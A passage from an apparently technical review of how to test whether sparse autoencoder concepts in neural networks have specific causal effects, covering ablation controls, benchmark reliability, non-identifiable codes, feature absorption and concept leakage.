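5. Repeat the whole procedure with an autoencoder whose directions are random, to find out how much of the result comes from having thousands of directions to choose from.

Researchers often do only half of the third part, either activating the concept or deactivating it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of language models, relies on activation, because deactivating one concept understates its role when several concepts contribute to the same behavior or when the model can recover the same information from another token. But the paper acknowledges that activation pushes the network into unusual states. Activation also shows only what effects a concept can have, not which ones it normally has.

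The random directions in the fourth part can be too weak a control. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, estimated that the output of four language models is sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a typical activation, about 1% of the available dimensions. Most of a random vector falls outside these directions and has little effect on the output. Any direction that the network uses, even for the wrong concept, is likely to have a larger effect. The experiments on value-like and pointer-like concepts therefore used other, equally active concepts as a stricter control.

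### An audit with known answers

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal ran most of this test on 32 synthetic features, each present in 5% of inputs. A small network compressed the features into eight numbers, representing 22 of them well and dropping the other ten. Bal then trained two SAEs on the eight numbers, each with 128 concepts. One SAE could use four concepts at a time, and the other could use 13.

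Under the usual check, a feature counts as recovered if its true direction and some concept's decoder direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. By this standard, the SAE with four active concepts recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs.

Bal next deactivated each matched concept on inputs containing only its feature, and activated it on inputs without the feature. These are the results from the final version of the experiment:

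| | Four active concepts | 13 active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the concept is never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of deactivation | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median specificity of activation | 37.7 | 16.9 |

Most matches were therefore real and very specific. But in the SAE with perfect recovery, two matched concepts were not active on any of 500 inputs that contained their feature, so deactivating them had no effect, even though their directions matched those of their features with similarities above 0.999.

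This happened because the network saved space by storing some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one concept for each line, and its encoder cannot produce negative values, so the concept was active for one feature and never for the other. A comparison that ignores the sign matches the concept to both features. For one pair, deactivation had a specificity of 535 for the first feature and zero for the second.

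But forcing the same concept to a negative value produced the second feature, with a specificity of 310. The two SAEs had five such pairs in total, with activation specificities between 143 and 310 and deactivation effects of exactly zero. Bal concludes that the concept can be used to steer these features but not to monitor them. However, the encoder never produces negative values, so this experiment tests the decoder's direction, not what the concept does in a real code.

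Bal almost missed this result because of a sign error. His first program always pushed a matched concept in the positive direction. In a check on a small model, the concept pointed the opposite way from its feature, with a weight of −0.82. The model's output could not fall below zero, so leaving out the other weights, it was $\max(0, -0.82\,t)$ for a push of size $t$. The program recorded 0.0 for a push of +1, although a push of −1 would have given 0.82. Bal changed the program to store the sign separately and to require it before running. He also reports how often the concept was active alongside every specificity, because a zero can mean a weak effect, a concept that was already off or a mistake like this one.

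The audit's most striking figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 concepts (77%) matched by the SAE with 13 active concepts were never active. Bal's summary describes this as a share of the features that passed the recovery test, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing. The rest were poor matches to begin with. That SAE recovered only about 11% of the features in the earlier runs, against 82% in the final one, so its results depend heavily on the details of training.

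Specificity was much lower in a real model. Bal tested 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, on a published SAE for GPT-2, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had a match, even after Bal lowered the required similarity to 0.5. One match was never active, and the median specificity of deactivation was 1.63, barely above the level expected from general damage.

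### Scores that look only at the last token

People who want to intervene on a behaviour usually start by ranking concepts by how closely each concept's activity follows that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen tested whether such rankings predict an intervention's effects. They used four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language.

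Suppose a concept is active on "Turkey" in the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", with a value of 5, and inactive on "speak". Zeroing it everywhere removes $5\,d_k$ at "Turkey", which can still affect the answer through attention. A score that reads only the last token predicts the effect as

$$\text{predicted change} = \beta \times (\text{change at the last token})$$

where $\beta$ is the slope relating the last token's activation along $d_k$ to the log-probability of the answer. Nothing changes at the last token, so the prediction is zero for any $\beta$.

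Guo and colleagues examined 756 pairs of a concept and a task. Zeroing the concept had a non-negligible estimated effect in 548 pairs, and in 213 of these (39%) the concept was never active at the last token. They estimated these effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. When they actually zeroed single concepts, the gradient estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. The last-token score had the right sign in 17–35%, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

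If we replace each concept with its average instead of zero, this group of 213 becomes empty. The concept's average over the task is above zero, so the replacement switches the concept on slightly at the last token, where it had been off. This is partly why the score now predicts some change, but the score is no better at detecting what happens on "Turkey". The predictions did not reliably improve either, as the share with the wrong sign rose from 11% to 29% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13% to 35% in Llama-3.1-8B, and fell slightly in GPT-2.

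Averaging the score over all the tokens in the prompt is a more direct remedy. With averaging, the share of pairs whose score did not change with the intervention fell to 2% or less, but the averaged scores still overstated the effects, and between 16% and 54% of them had the wrong sign.

### Why single deactivations mislead

Even a perfectly measured deactivation can give the wrong impression when concepts interact. Take three decoders with one output each, and the code $(1, 1)$:

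| Decoder | Output | Drop without $c_1$ | Drop without $c_2$ | Sum of the two | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1 + c_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $\max(c_1, c_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c_1 c_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, each concept is a backup for the other. Removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that the decoder uses neither. In the third row, as in the earlier lamp example, the decoder needs both concepts, so the separate effects add up to twice the output.

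Deactivating both concepts together reveals both problems. The joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects is 0 when the concepts act independently, +1 for the backups, and −1 for the pair that the decoder needs together.

If two concepts back each other up, as in the second row, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite in an SAE for a model of gene activity. For all 20 pairs of related concepts tested, removing both had a smaller effect than the sum (median ratio 0.74). The paper calls this redundancy, but it is closer to the third row, or to a case where removing either concept damages the same later concepts, which can be damaged only once.

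For example, Guo and colleagues gave a language model the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The gradient estimates for ten concepts added up to an increase of 0.176 in the standardised log-probability of "Italian", but zeroing all ten together lowered it by 0.142. Interactions between the concepts could explain the discrepancy, but a gradient can also be wrong about a large change to a single concept. When the researchers separated the two causes, interactions accounted for most of the discrepancy in only one of the four models.

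An SAE with 16,000 concepts has about 128 million pairs, too many to test them all, so experimenters have to guess which concepts belong together. They can look for similar labels or similar decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains why the inputs that activate the concepts are a poor guide. An SAE may split "colour" into several concepts that produce nearly the same output, but each is active only when colour occurs in a particular kind of sentence. In standard SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant concepts belonged to a redundant pair. Removing a larger group of concepts does more damage whatever the group contains, so the control has to be a group of the same size.

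### Information left in the reconstruction error

The backup can also be the part of the concept that the SAE fails to capture. This part remains in the reconstruction error, which survives the intervention if an experimenter edits the original activation instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose an activation contains three units of "beard", of which the SAE captures two, and a later layer detects a beard whenever it receives at least half a unit. Zeroing the concept leaves one unit in the error, so the layer still detects a beard.

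The check is to remove the concept and the error separately and then together:

| | Error kept | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept kept | 3 units, beard | 2 units, beard |
| Concept removed | 1 unit, beard | 0 units, no beard |

This is the $\max$ example again, with the error as the second concept. Only the bottom right cell shows that the network had been using the information. In a real network, removing the error also removes everything else the error contains, so the experimenter has to compare the two cells in the right-hand column. If the network works badly in both, the test is inconclusive, and the experimenter can instead train a classifier to detect the concept from the error alone.

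A large effect when the reconstruction error is kept rules out this explanation for the concepts tested. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* added the error back in its labelling experiment and accuracy still collapsed, so the information in the error was not enough to do the task.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without giving a concept its own entry in the code. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. An experimenter looking for a rare concept in such an SAE would probably find no single entry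 to deactivate, and part of the information about the concept would be in the reconstruction error.

### Codes the decoder never received in training

Deactivation can also create a combination of concepts that never occurs. Suppose two concepts are always present or absent together, so that during training the decoder receives only the codes $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, for which it has to output 0 and 2. The functions $c_1 + c_2$, $2c_1$ and $2c_2$ all do this. But removing the first concept from $(1, 1)$ lowers the output by 1, 2 or 0 respectively, so the measured effect depends on which function the decoder happened to learn.

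We can check whether an intervention produces an unrealistic code by comparing the changed code with codes from real inputs. If it is much further from the nearest real code than real codes usually are from each other, we should put little trust in the result. A better intervention takes the concept's value from a real input that lacks the concept but is otherwise similar. If no such input exists, neither the data nor the intervention can separate the concept from the one that occurs with it.

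An SAE's decoder is linear, so the risk lies in the layers that follow, and it grows with the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues pushed activations along the directions of selected concepts. When the push matched the concept's highest natural value, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of the concepts, depending on the model. At five times that value, the share rose to 65–74%. Repeating an intervention at several strengths shows where its effect changes qualitatively.

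Distance alone can also mislead. Guo and colleagues calculated that over 99.9% of the length of a typical edit lay outside the space spanned by the differences between the activations they had observed. But each calculation used at most eleven prompts, and the differences between their activations span at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so almost any direction would lie outside that space. The researchers draw no conclusion from this result about the full range of activations, and a useful check needs far more real examples.

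### What the benchmarks find

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put several intervention tests into a standard suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Three of the tests bear directly on specificity:

- RAVEL replaces some of the concept values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a selection learned from examples. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The cause score measures the first and the isolation score the second, and the overall score is their average.
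- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and zeroes the concepts most relevant to one of them. It measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, then zeroes the concepts for gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at professions.

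TPP and SCR use zeroing because zeroing works only if the experimenter has found all the concepts that carry the information. *Many Are My Names* avoids deactivation for the same reason. This sensitivity to redundancy is a fault in a test of one concept's influence, but not in a test of how neatly the SAE separates concepts, which should detect redundancy. TPP and SCR don't run the rest of the language model, so they measure what a classifier can find in the reconstruction rather than a downstream effect.

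In 2025, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels, did best on all three tests at the usual levels of sparsity. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs, but it was the only one that generally separated concepts better as the number of concepts grew. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs of other kinds split concepts into fragments, so zeroing a fixed number of fragments removes less of each concept.

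Later work found problems with two of the three tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had built the data in *SynthSAEBench* because benchmarks on real language models were too noisy to distinguish similar designs. An artificial SAE with perfect directions and values scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When SCR removed 500 concepts, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). One likely reason is that a perfect SAE represents gender with very few concepts, so most of the hundreds that the test removes are useful ones.

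When TPP removed ten concepts, its scores had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). The correlation was higher (0.42) for features that the SAEs were too small to include, where TPP should have found nothing. When the tests removed 500 concepts from real activations, both scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, which leaves RAVEL as the main test in this group that supports the 2025 ranking.

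RAVEL is more repeatable, but its average can hide a trade-off between cause and isolation. When Chanin ran it five times on one SAE, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score but only 0.001 for the average, so isolation must have fallen by almost the same amount as cause rose. The two scores should therefore be read separately. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation in one design. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so the design's average of 0.72 should be compared with a baseline of 0.5 rather than 0.

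This matters for the comparison with random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts of them fixed at random values:

| SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.63 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | up to 0.78 |

They conclude that good causal editing does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, citing a score of 0.73 for a random baseline against 0.72 for full training. The 0.73 comes from the last row, the least random baseline, where decoder directions only have to stay "close" to their starting directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The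 baseline with a fully fixed decoder did clearly worse. Its gain over 0.5, the score for doing nothing, was about half of the trained SAE's gain or less. Still, random directions with a trained encoder and a learned selection scored well above 0.5, so a moderate RAVEL score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned any particular concept.

More training data did not help either. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641.

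### Why some directions have little influence

Sometimes a concept passes every check on the code and still barely affects the output. Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for language models. They measure how strongly a concept appears by the total probability $P$ of the words that express it. For a small push $v$ to the activation, the change in this probability is approximately

$$\Delta P \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\ \cdot\ \sigma_p(r)\ \cdot\ \operatorname{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

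Here $J$ maps a change in the activation to changes in the logits, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The terms $\sigma_p$ and $\operatorname{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the logits. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $P$ is 0.0001, so the same push has one-fiftieth of the effect in the second context. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others, and it can be negative.

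Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four models. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that pushing towards a concept made its words less likely. The formula is a mathematical identity for very small pushes, so some such pattern was inevitable, but the experiment showed that it also holds for pushes of a realistic size. The directions came from average differences and linear classifiers, not from SAEs, although the formula doesn't depend on where a direction comes from.

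The best direction for a concept also changed between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", pushing towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had an estimated effect on the answer 3.2 times that of the same push at the final token. The final token had more capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word.

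A weak effect in one context may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the concept. Before dismissing a concept, an experimenter can calculate the three factors and repeat the test in a context where the concept's words are possible but not certain. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) similarly predicts collateral change, using properties of SAE concepts to estimate how far an intervention's effects will spread and how stable they will be across contexts.

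## What a decoded change leaves undetermined about a concept's meaning

Even when an intervention passes every test of specificity, the concept's meaning can remain undetermined, because the tests cover only one encoder and one decoder. A different pair could reconstruct the same inputs equally well from a different code.

The proof takes two lines. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Multiply the code by $M$, and let a new decoder undo the multiplication before decoding as usual:

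$$c' = Mc, \qquad D'(c') = D(M^{-1}c')$$

$$D'(c') = D(M^{-1}Mc) = D(c)$$

Every reconstruction stays the same, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either code. The decoded differences can change, however. Suppose a linear decoder outputs two numbers, one for how old a face looks and one for its glasses, and the code has an entry for each. Now take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

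For one face, the two codes compare as follows:

| | Original code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Values for age and glasses | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Decoder direction for age | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction for glasses | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reconstruction | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Reconstruction without "glasses" | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the original code, deactivating "glasses" removes only the glasses. In the new code, it also makes the face look younger, because the age entry now records how much older the face looks than its glasses would suggest. The "glasses" entry has the same value in both codes for every face, so the same pictures activate it most strongly and a labeller would give it the same name. Each decoded difference correctly shows the effect of deactivating "glasses", but only for the decoder that produced it.

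If $M$ only reorders or rescales the entries, zeroing a concept removes the same thing as before, since a value twice as large multiplies a direction half as long. Matrices that mix entries can change what zeroing removes. A sparsity penalty excludes many of these because they would turn a code of mostly zeros into one of mostly nonzero entries. The penalty in a variational autoencoder compares codes with a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so it does not by itself favour a code over a rotated version of it.

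### How much the concepts vary in practice

The concepts an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only these weights. They matched the concepts of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a concept as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 concepts each, shared 42% of them. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 concepts each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the concepts in each one appeared in none of the others.

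Larger SAEs and SAEs that allowed more active concepts per token agreed less. Longer training and more data increased agreement. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its concepts with one trained on 500 million, and an SAE trained on 50 million shared 29%. Both reconstructed activations nearly as well as the SAE trained on 500 million.

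Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, though their test was less demanding than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. About 52% of the concepts reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Deactivating stable concepts damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions more than deactivating four times as many unstable ones. The concepts that depend most on the starting weights therefore tend to matter least individually.

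Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable concepts from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divides it differently, so these concepts are not simply noise. They reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a direction from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

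A label can therefore accurately describe a concept in one SAE that has no close counterpart in another. One of Paulo and Belrose's concepts responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. Deactivating the citation concept would show what the model loses without that direction, but it wouldn't show that the model treats such citations as a unit. A high label score doesn't show this either, because Gerasimov and colleagues also got high scores from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, where hardly any concepts were stable.

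Codes written in text have the same problem. A natural language autoencoder that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

As Li's shuffled SAEs showed, two concepts with the same decoder direction may still have different effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that such concepts may never be active on the same input, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. If the later layers respond linearly, the similarity of the concepts' downstream effects is a product:

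$$s_{\text{effect}} = s_{\text{activity}} \times s_{\text{direction}}$$

Here $s_{\text{activity}}$ compares when and how strongly the concepts are active, and $s_{\text{direction}}$ compares their directions after the later layers have transformed them. If both are 0.8, the effects have a similarity of only 0.64. In vision encoders, Li used the concepts' direction, activity and strength at the edited layer to predict whether pairs would have matching downstream effects, and the predictions were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs.

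Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use human-labelled concepts as a partial reference for choosing among SAEs. One of their tests measures how much of a concept bottleneck model's directions an SAE can rebuild by adding up its own. On ImageNet photographs, an untrained random SAE scored 0.87 and a trained one only 0.17, because a large set of random directions can combine to approximate almost anything. The trained SAE was much better at predicting the values of the labelled concepts (0.71 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect). Agreement on the labelled concepts is some evidence for an SAE, but it doesn't test the thousands of unlabelled ones.

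### Assumptions that restore a unique code

The proof allows any invertible matrix, but assumptions about how the data were generated can exclude matrices that mix concepts. More data cannot replace such assumptions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same concepts, but only if all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same concepts.

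Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, give an example of a sufficient assumption. Suppose a language model predicts from short biographies whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends on gender. Goyal and colleagues first assume that the concepts affect the scores for the model's behaviour linearly, which leaves an unknown invertible matrix, as in the proof. They then assume that for every concept, some pair of behaviours differs by that concept alone. Male and female accountants provide such a pair for gender. This second assumption leaves only matrices that reorder or rescale the concepts.

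On simulated data that satisfied these assumptions, their method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 for how well it separated the true concepts, while the same network without the second constraint scored between 0 and 0.54. Nobody can check directly whether the assumptions hold for a real model.

Weaker assumptions may identify a group of entries without identifying the entries inside it. For example, an additive autoencoder decodes two blocks of its code separately and adds the results:

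$$D(c) = D_1(c^{(1)}) + D_2(c^{(2)})$$

Under suitable conditions, training recovers the correct blocks, but possibly in a different order and with an invertible change inside each one. This is called block identifiability. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that these changes preserve the meaning of interventions on whole blocks, as long as we keep track of which block stands for which concept.

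Mixing entries from different blocks carries no such guarantee. Suppose two on-off concepts have the values $x_1$ and $x_2$. A new code keeps $x_2$ but replaces $x_1$ with an entry that is 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they are equal. To switch off the first concept in this code, we have to set the new entry to $x_2$, so no fixed value works for every input.

Zaghw and colleagues tested whether edits carry over between independently trained additive autoencoders. They generated data from a formula with two concepts, each paired with a second property that an edit should leave unchanged. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two numbers. Only the reference and four of the others reconstructed the data well enough to keep.

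Zaghw and colleagues used labelled examples to identify which block of the reference autoencoder's code stood for which concept. To edit a concept, they moved its block to the nearest value that represented the desired concept value. They then translated the edited block for each of the other autoencoders, using a map fitted to the codes that the reference and that autoencoder gave the same inputs. They knew the formula that generated the data, so they could compare each decoded result with the exact output for a change in that concept alone. The normalised error was at most 0.012, not far above the 0.007 to 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit.

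This is good evidence that edits can keep their meaning across different codes when the assumptions hold. But the decoders had the same additive form as the data, and the researchers knew how many blocks to look for. With an SAE, an experimenter would first have to find out which concepts belong in a block. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that looking for these blocks is worthwhile, since groups of concepts recurred even where single concepts did not.

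### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity assumption behind SAEs can also favour a misleading code, for example through splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a general concept with several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" concept that becomes separate concepts for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the model uses any punctuation mark to find the end of a phrase, deactivating the "comma" concept tests only part of how it does so.

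In absorption, the general concept survives but has gaps. Imagine an SAE with a concept for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", which gives the code $(1, 1)$, while "sun" has the code $(1, 0)$. The matrix $M$ from the example with glasses leaves $(1, 0)$ alone and turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The new code reconstructs both words perfectly and needs one active concept for "short" instead of two, so the sparsity penalty prefers it. (With the faces, $M$ would give a young person with glasses a negative age entry, which an SAE can't produce. Here that never happens, because "short" always starts with S.)

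The table shows what deactivation removes on the word "short":

| Concept set to zero | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | The first letter | Nothing |
| "Short" | The rest of the word's meaning | Both |

An experimenter who deactivated "starts with S" would see an effect on "sun" but none on "short". They might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

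*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case from a spelling task. Zeroing the concept for "short" lowered the correct first letter's logit by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter's. Zeroing any other concept changed this difference by less than 0.5. A linear classifier used a direction to recognise the first letter, and the effect disappeared when researchers removed that direction from the "short" concept. This is convincing evidence of absorption, but only for one concept in one SAE.

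The overlap does not have to be perfect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports simulations in which the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general concept was still active alongside the specific one, but more weakly, so deactivating it would show only part of its role.

Experimenters can look for absorption by training a classifier to recognise the general property. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test that finds words where the classifier recognises the letter but the general concept is inactive, then checks whether another active concept points in the classifier's direction. If one does, the experimenter has to deactivate it too.

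Specific concepts can also disappear into a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when an SAE should represent apples, bananas and pears with a single "fruit" direction. Let $\lambda$ be the penalty for each active concept, and let each fruit differ from the shared direction by $\alpha$. Representing $k$ fruits separately costs $k\lambda$, and using the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

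$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens once the penalty exceeds 0.375. Deactivating "apple" then also deactivates "pear". Newer training methods such as *C²R* (2026), which encourages an SAE to use concepts consistently across inputs, reduce splitting and absorption but do not eliminate them.

### Leakage

A concept can have an accurate label and still carry other information in its exact value. Suppose a "fur" entry should only record whether an animal has fur, but it is usually 0.7 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. Setting it to zero removes both the fur and a clue about the species. If the decoded animal then looks less like a dog, we might wrongly conclude that the decoder relies on fur to draw dogs.

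A better test is to change the value but keep the label the same. For example, setting the entry to 0.8 for both animals still labels them as furry. If the decoded picture or a later prediction changes anyway, the decoder or the later network is using something beyond the label.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained a concept bottleneck model with full labels to recognise only 4s and 5s, and then gave it the other eight digits. A classifier could use the model's two concept values to tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, although those values should have been useless for these eight digits.

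In *Glance Nets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated the experiment. They measured leakage as twice the difference between the accuracy and 50%, so 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect accuracy. The bottleneck model's leakage was about 28%, or an accuracy of 64%. In a second test, they trained models to recognise the shape, size and rotation of objects that stayed near the centre of the picture. When the objects moved, a classifier could predict their position from these concepts, with 80% leakage.

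Their own model, a Glance Net, is a variational autoencoder whose code has labelled and unlabelled entries. It rejects any image that it reconstructs badly or whose code is far from those of the training classes. This reduced leakage to about 2% on the digits and almost nothing on the moving objects. Without the rejection step, leakage was about 30% for the digits and 98% for the objects, so the concepts themselves were no cleaner than before. The Glance Net rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and Marconato and colleagues replaced its answers for these with random guesses. Rejection prevents a classifier from exploiting leaked information, but it doesn't help an experimenter who wants to know what a concept's value contains.

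A later paper by the same researchers, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), gives a more general definition. Let $y$ be something that the concepts should not reveal. Leakage is the improvement in the best possible prediction of $y$ from knowing the concept code:

$$\Lambda = \max_q\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y \mid c)\big] - \max_r\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln r(y)\big]$$

If $y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best prediction without the code gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69. If predictions made with the code are 90% confident and right 90% of the time, the score rises to −0.33, so the leakage is about 0.37.

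### Facts about the data and facts about the code

Suppose an autoencoder learns from photographs in which only men have beards, and deactivating its "beard" concept also makes the decoded face look more feminine. The correlation in the photographs might have affected the encoder, the decoder or both, so three separate claims need checking:

| Claim | It concerns | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
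| Only men have beards | The data | Count the photographs |
| The "beard" entry responds to a person's sex | The encoder | Change the person's sex in the picture, keep the beard and encode again |
| The "beard" entry affects how masculine the face looks | The decoder | Change only that entry and decode |

A decoded difference tests only the last claim. The "beard" entry might respond only to beards, while the decoder has learned to draw a masculine jaw whenever the entry is active. Or the entry might respond to both beards and jaws.

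A good code could keep the two properties in separate entries despite their correlation. *Glance Nets* points out that properties can be statistically related through a common cause even if changing one would not change the other. For example, shaving off a man's beard does not change his sex. Training on some pictures of bearded women, real or edited, would encourage the autoencoder to separate the two properties.

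Sometimes two concepts change together because of a third that nobody has listed. Parisini and colleagues imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But going down into the Earth shortens both distances, if we measure them along a sphere at the traveller's depth. If changing one entry of a code shortened both distances, this person would probably think the entry mixed two concepts, when it actually represents depth.

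### Alignment with a person's concepts

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues argue that a code is interpretable only to a particular person. A doctor may find the concept "intraepithelial" essential, while a patient does not know what it means. A code is aligned with someone's concepts if that person can name its entries in their own vocabulary and the names keep their usual meaning.

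Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a set of knobs, each of which controls one property of the world that they understand. The person turns the "size" knob, sees which entry of the code changes and calls that entry "size". This works reliably under two conditions:

- Each entry depends on only one of the person's concepts.
- As the concept increases, the entry's average value always rises or always falls.

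The usual measures of whether concepts are separate test only the first condition. An entry could depend only on size and still have the value 3 for small objects, 1 for medium ones and 2 for large ones. Raising it from 1 to 2 would make a medium object large, but raising it to 3 would make the object small. Nobody could predict from these values what setting the entry to zero would do.

The first condition can apply to blocks of entries instead of single entries. Two numbers that describe an object's position by angle and distance are interpretable together, even though neither matches "left" or "up". A block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would not meet the condition, because people have no natural way to think of them as one concept.

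Deactivating an entry of the code shows how it affects the picture, but not which properties of the world activate it, which turning the knobs would show. Even if deactivating an entry removes only a hat, umbrellas might activate it too. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend changing properties of the input and measuring the code, for example with Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score. For the second condition, they suggest checking whether larger changes in a property produce larger changes in the code.

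Decoded pictures can still provide evidence about alignment. A traversal shows whether raising an entry steadily enlarges the hat, and a person can try to predict each picture before seeing it. If the person's predictions are wrong, the name is misleading, at least for this decoder. The evidence is less direct for an SAE trained on a language model's activations, because the person sees only a change in the model's predictions.

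When one concept causes another, a decoded change can also differ from what a person expects, even if each entry matches the person's concept perfectly. Someone who knows about hot metal expects its colour to change with its temperature. As with the pendulum and its shadow, switching off "hot" while the other entries stay fixed can leave a cold bar glowing red.

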